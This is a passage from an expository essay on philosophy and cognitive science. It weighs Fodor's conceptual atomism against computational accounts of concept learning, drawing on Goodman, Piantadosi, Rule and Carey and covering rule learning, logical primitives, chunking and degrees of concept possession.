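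In one experiment the researchers modelled, people learned from nine examples. A rule with one feature classifies seven of them correctly, and a rule with four features classifies all nine correctly. Before the examples are considered, the short rule is tens of thousands of times more probable. If each mistake divides a rule's probability by about 2.7, the short rule's two mistakes reduce it by a factor of about 7, so it remains much more probable than the long rule. If each mistake divides it by about 400, two mistakes reduce it by a factor of 160,000, and the long rule becomes more probable. Seeing the examples repeatedly increases the penalty for each mistake, since an exception becomes harder to dismiss as a fluke. By adjusting only this penalty, the researchers could explain 98% of the variation in how people sorted 16 items.

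The model also shows how strict rules can produce typicality effects. A learner who is unsure which rule is right will be most confident about items that fit all the likely rules. For example, people had never seen one item that fitted all the likeliest rules, yet they put it into the category 82% of the time, about as often as the best of the examples they had studied. But uncertainty can't easily explain why 3 seems a better odd number than 27 to people who know exactly what an odd number is.

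Atomists can accept all these results. The participants already had concepts such as LARGE and FILLED, and they learned to combine them, as people do when they learn what "flurg" means. The experimenters also made sure that every species had a definition. Goodman and colleagues suggest that a concept, once learned, can serve as a feature in later rules, so people might eventually build many concepts from a few features. Their experiments don't show that this process could produce BOTTLE.

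### Which operations people use

The length of a rule depends on which operations count as single steps. "Red or square, but not both" takes four operations if the mind has only AND, OR and NOT, because the shortest version is (RED OR SQUARE) AND NOT (RED AND SQUARE). It takes one if the mind also has a primitive XOR, which means "one or the other, but not both". If people find this rule much harder to learn than "red or square", XOR is probably not one of their primitives.

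Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, used this reasoning on a large scale. They asked 1,596 people to work out the meaning of "wudsy", an alien word that applied to some of the shapes in each set they saw. The word could have any of 108 meanings, from "circle" to "the same shape as another object which is blue". The researchers then compared how well different sets of primitives predicted people's answers, including answers not used to fit the models.

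The single operation NAND can build every rule of this kind that doesn't compare objects. NAND(A, B) is true unless A and B are both true, so "A or B" becomes NAND(NAND(A, A), NAND(B, B)). But people don't seem to learn as if NAND were their only operation. For these rules, a model with AND, OR, NOT and two further operations explained 88% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 84% for a model with only NAND, a small but statistically reliable difference. The results did not distinguish between the best few sets of operations. For the full range of concepts, adding "some object" and "every object" improved the predictions, but adding "some colour" or "some shape" made them worse.

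If this is right, the mind uses more operations than it strictly needs. That would weaken the argument that concepts must have parts because a small stock of primitives is more economical. But the participants were adults, who may have built some of these operations out of simpler ones as children. Piantadosi and colleagues also say that concepts of natural kinds may work quite differently from rules.

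Participants' descriptions of their rules were often ambiguous. Some people wrote "tallest" for rules that allowed ties, and others for rules that didn't. This is some evidence that they were not thinking in English.

### Nothing left to express

Rule and Piantadosi apply the computational approach to every concept, not just rules about shapes. They start from the mathematician Alan Turing's discovery in 1936 that a single machine can carry out every computation that any other machine can. Systems with this ability are called universal, and some are very simple. One has only two basic symbols, K and S, which follow these rules:

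K x y = x

S x y z = x z (y z)

K takes two things and returns the first. S applies x to z, and then applies the result to whatever y gives for z. They can be combined into an operation that returns whatever it receives:

S K K x = K x (K x) = x

Neither S nor K does this alone. Longer combinations can carry out every possible computation.

Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal too. Turing based his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and people can learn to use universal systems and reason about them. If concepts are computations, a universal mind can already express every possible concept. Fodor was then right that learning can't increase a mind's expressive power, but only because that power is already at its maximum. A child who learns a concept is finding a useful program among all those she could run.

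Susan Carey thinks that learning can add expressive power. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, her reply to Rey, Carey (2014) grants that learners can't do this merely by combining their primitives logically, but says that people can also create primitives that their old ones can't define. She also objects to saying that people have every concept they could ever come to have, because in that sense of "have", even someone who thought that nothing was innate would have to agree that people have all their concepts at birth.

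Rule and Piantadosi's argument has a gap, because a system that can run every program may not be able to think about everything. On Fodor's theory, ZEBRA means zebra because of its link with zebras. A universal computer in a sealed room could run any program a zoologist's mind runs and still have no symbol with that link. Similarly, a person on Putnam's Twin Earth could run the same program as someone on Earth but be thinking about a different liquid.

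Rule and Piantadosi respond to a similar worry by saying that if the mind is a computation, its concepts must be computations too. Fodor agreed that thinking is computation but denied that computation gives symbols their meaning. It is therefore plausible that people have nothing left to gain in what they can compute. Whether the same is true of what they can think about depends on a theory of meaning, and Rule and Piantadosi deliberately avoid choosing one.

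### Five symbols at a time

A universal machine needs unlimited memory, which people don't have. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't form the six-symbol thought ABCDEF. But it can form ABC and name it P, then form DEF and name it Q. It can now think PQ, which has the same content as ABCDEF but uses only two symbols. Psychologists call this chunking. Because the mind can also name combinations of P and Q, there is no fixed limit on how complex its concepts can become.

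The definition of LIFT shows how this might help with an ordinary thought. The thought that Mary wants John to lift the box needs seven symbols if the mind has no symbol for lifting:

WANT(MARY, CAUSE(JOHN, GO(BOX, UP)))

With a name for the chunk, it needs only five:

WANT(MARY, LIFT(JOHN, BOX))

Fodor accepted in 1975 that learning a language could similarly extend what people can think in practice. He set this aside because he was asking what a mind could express with unlimited memory, and chunking adds nothing to that. But people's memory is limited, so chunking seems to be enough to give them thoughts that they couldn't have had before.

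It is less clear that a named chunk supports the definitional view. Chunking saves memory only if P replaces A, B and C in the thought. If thinking PQ meant using all six original symbols, the thought would still be too long. So in the thought about Mary, LIFT does not contain CAUSE. LIFT is therefore primitive if a concept counts as complex only when a thinker has to use its parts whenever she uses it. Some researchers who build learning programs likewise call any symbol that a program can refer to by name "primitive".

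But if LIFT applies to whatever meets its stored definition, the definition still explains what the concept refers to and how the child learned it. The symbol would be simple only in the way an abbreviation is. If the child later notices that frightening a pigeon into the air isn't lifting it, she may drop the definition and keep the symbol. LIFT would then need some other connection with lifting, such as the causal link that atomists propose. A concept might begin as a compound and become an atom, which would explain why people can learn it even though nobody can define it later.

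### Parts without meaning

Rule and Piantadosi argue that every concept must have parts of some kind, even if most lexical concepts can't be defined by other concepts. A text file containing only "Hello, World!" isn't made of smaller files, but it is made of bits. Similarly, DACHSHUND might not contain DOG or any other concept, but if it is a computation, it must be built from simpler operations. Universal systems of computation differ in their basic elements, so a computation can be simple in one and complex in another. Rule and Piantadosi conclude that Fodor was wrong to say that most lexical concepts have no internal structure.

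This doesn't refute atomism as defined here, because atomists deny only that concepts have meaningful parts. If DACHSHUND consists of operations like S and K, someone who thinks about dachshunds doesn't thereby think about S and K, or about anything they stand for. Atomists and their opponents disagree about how many concepts contain other concepts, and Rule and Piantadosi leave that question open.

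Their point matters for Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a primitive concept by testing hypotheses. If the mind can also build hypotheses from parts that are not concepts, a combination of those parts might express the right hypothesis. A person could then build a concept even though it is an atom.

Treating concepts as programs might also explain why "paint" is so hard to define. The concept could consist of computations for which English has no words, so any English definition would be a poor translation. Jackendoff defended unnamed parts in a similar way, and critics could object that such parts make definitions untestable. Researchers could test a program, though, by running it on awkward cases such as Michelangelo's brush. But Rule and Piantadosi don't offer a program for PAINT, so this explanation is only a possibility for now.

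They also think that internal structure explains how concepts combine. Suppose f squares a number and g subtracts one from it. Applying f twice to 3 gives 81, and applying g twice gives 1. The instruction to apply the function twice is the same, so the difference comes from what f and g do. BLUE SKY and SKY BLUE might similarly differ because BLUE does one thing to SKY and SKY does another to BLUE. The example shows that programs can combine, but an atomist can also explain it by what the concepts mean and the order in which they combine.

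### Telling DOG from CAT

Rule and Piantadosi also argue that concepts must have internal structure, or the mind couldn't tell them apart. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms differ because they contain different numbers of protons, and they argue that DOG and CAT must likewise differ inside. If the two differed only in a label or in where the mind stored them, the concepts themselves would be identical. Only the larger structures that included the labels would differ, and those would have parts.

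Rule and Piantadosi are right that two symbols must differ in some way, but the difference doesn't have to be in their parts. S and K have no parts within their system, but each follows its own rule. The black and white squares in another of their examples differ in colour, not in what they contain. An atomist can also say that what Rule and Piantadosi call a label is simply the symbol.

In practice, a brain with many thousands of symbols probably distinguishes them by patterns of simpler elements. Patterns of 16 ones and zeros allow 65,536 combinations, enough for the 60,000 words that an American high school graduate knows. But none of the 16 positions would have to mean anything. The letters "b" and "d" differ only in which side of the upright the curve is on, and neither side has a meaning. So even if concepts need internal structure to differ from one another, that structure could be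 meaningless.

### Having a concept by degrees

Fodor treated having a concept as all or nothing. Rule and Piantadosi think it comes in degrees. They illustrate this with different ways of getting the text of *The Hobbit* onto a computer screen. They estimate that the book contains about 587,000 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Any word processor can display the book if someone types it in, but some could make this much easier. The table shows how much information the user would have to supply.

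| What the program provides | Information from the user | Share already in the program |
|---|---|---|
| A keyboard | About 587,000 bits | Almost none |
| An unlabelled button for each of 4,850 sentences | About 52,400 bits | 91% |
| An unlabelled button for each of 19 chapters | About 57 bits | Over 99.9% |
| One button for the whole book | Hardly any | Nearly all |

For the chapters, the user has to choose the right one of 19! possible orders, and log₂(19!) is about 57. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94% for the sentences, but that figure comes from natural logarithms, which don't measure information in bits.)

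They apply the same idea to concepts. If T(c) is the total information in a concept c, and R(c) is the amount a person must get from outside to bring it to mind, then:

Degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

Someone who knows nothing about engines has to get nearly all the information in CARBURETTOR from elsewhere, so she hardly has the concept. Someone who is thinking about carburettors needs no more information, so she has the concept completely. The result can be negative. Everyday ideas about space and time may get in the way of RELATIVITY, so that a learner needs more information than the concept contains. Anything that reduces R(c) counts as at least partly learning the concept.

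This captures something that an all-or-nothing view misses, since a mechanic and a person who has heard the word "carburettor" once do seem to differ in more than their beliefs. But the formula also measures how easily a concept comes to mind, which is different from having the concept. Someone who has repaired carburettors all morning will think of them more readily than she did the day before, but she already had the concept then. It also makes it hard to distinguish learning a concept from changing one's mind. A person who becomes surer that "flurg" means green will select GREEN more easily when she hears the word, although she had GREEN all along.

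Atomists and their opponents would also disagree about T(c). If BOTTLE is a definition, T(BOTTLE) includes the information in its conditions. If BOTTLE is a single symbol that gets its meaning from bottles, the symbol may contain only the few bits that distinguish it from other symbols. Rule and Piantadosi say their measure works with any theory of what concepts contain, but nobody could calculate a value for BOTTLE without first choosing a theory. Their only exact figures are for the text of *The Hobbit*, and they point out that having the concept THE HOBBIT doesn't require knowing the text.
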